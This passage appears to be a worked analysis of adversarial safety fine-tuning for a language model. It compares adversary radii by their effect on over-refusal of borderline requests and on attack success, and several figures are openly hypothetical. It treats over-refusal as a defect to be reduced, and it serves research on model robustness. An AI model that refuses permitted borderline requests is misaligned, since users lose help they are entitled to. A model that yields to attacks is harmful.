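| Radius 2 | 12% | 22% | 44% | 9% |
| Radius 4 | 30% | 38% | 38% | 7% |

Fine-tuning with no adversary lowers the win rate from 50% to 45%, which accounts for most of the early fall. The trainer should replace the benign answers with a KL penalty.

Between radius 0 and radius 2, refusals rise by 12 points on new borderline requests but by only 3 on the ones in the training set, which suggests too little training data. At radius 4, refusals rise sharply on both sets. Suppose that shifting the log-odds until the model refuses only 10% of new borderline requests raises attack success from 7% to 35%. The model is then barely better protected than the control, so the adversary is making harmful and harmless requests too similar to separate. Radius 4 also adds only 2 points of protection over radius 2, so the trainer can rule it out.

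The next round would use radii of 0 and 2, the KL penalty and three times as many borderline requests. Suppose over-refusal at radius 2 is now 14% on both sets, and a small shift in the log-odds lowers it to 10% while raising attack success only from 9% to 10%. The remaining problem is then the threshold, so the trainer can keep the radius and double the weight of the borderline requests.
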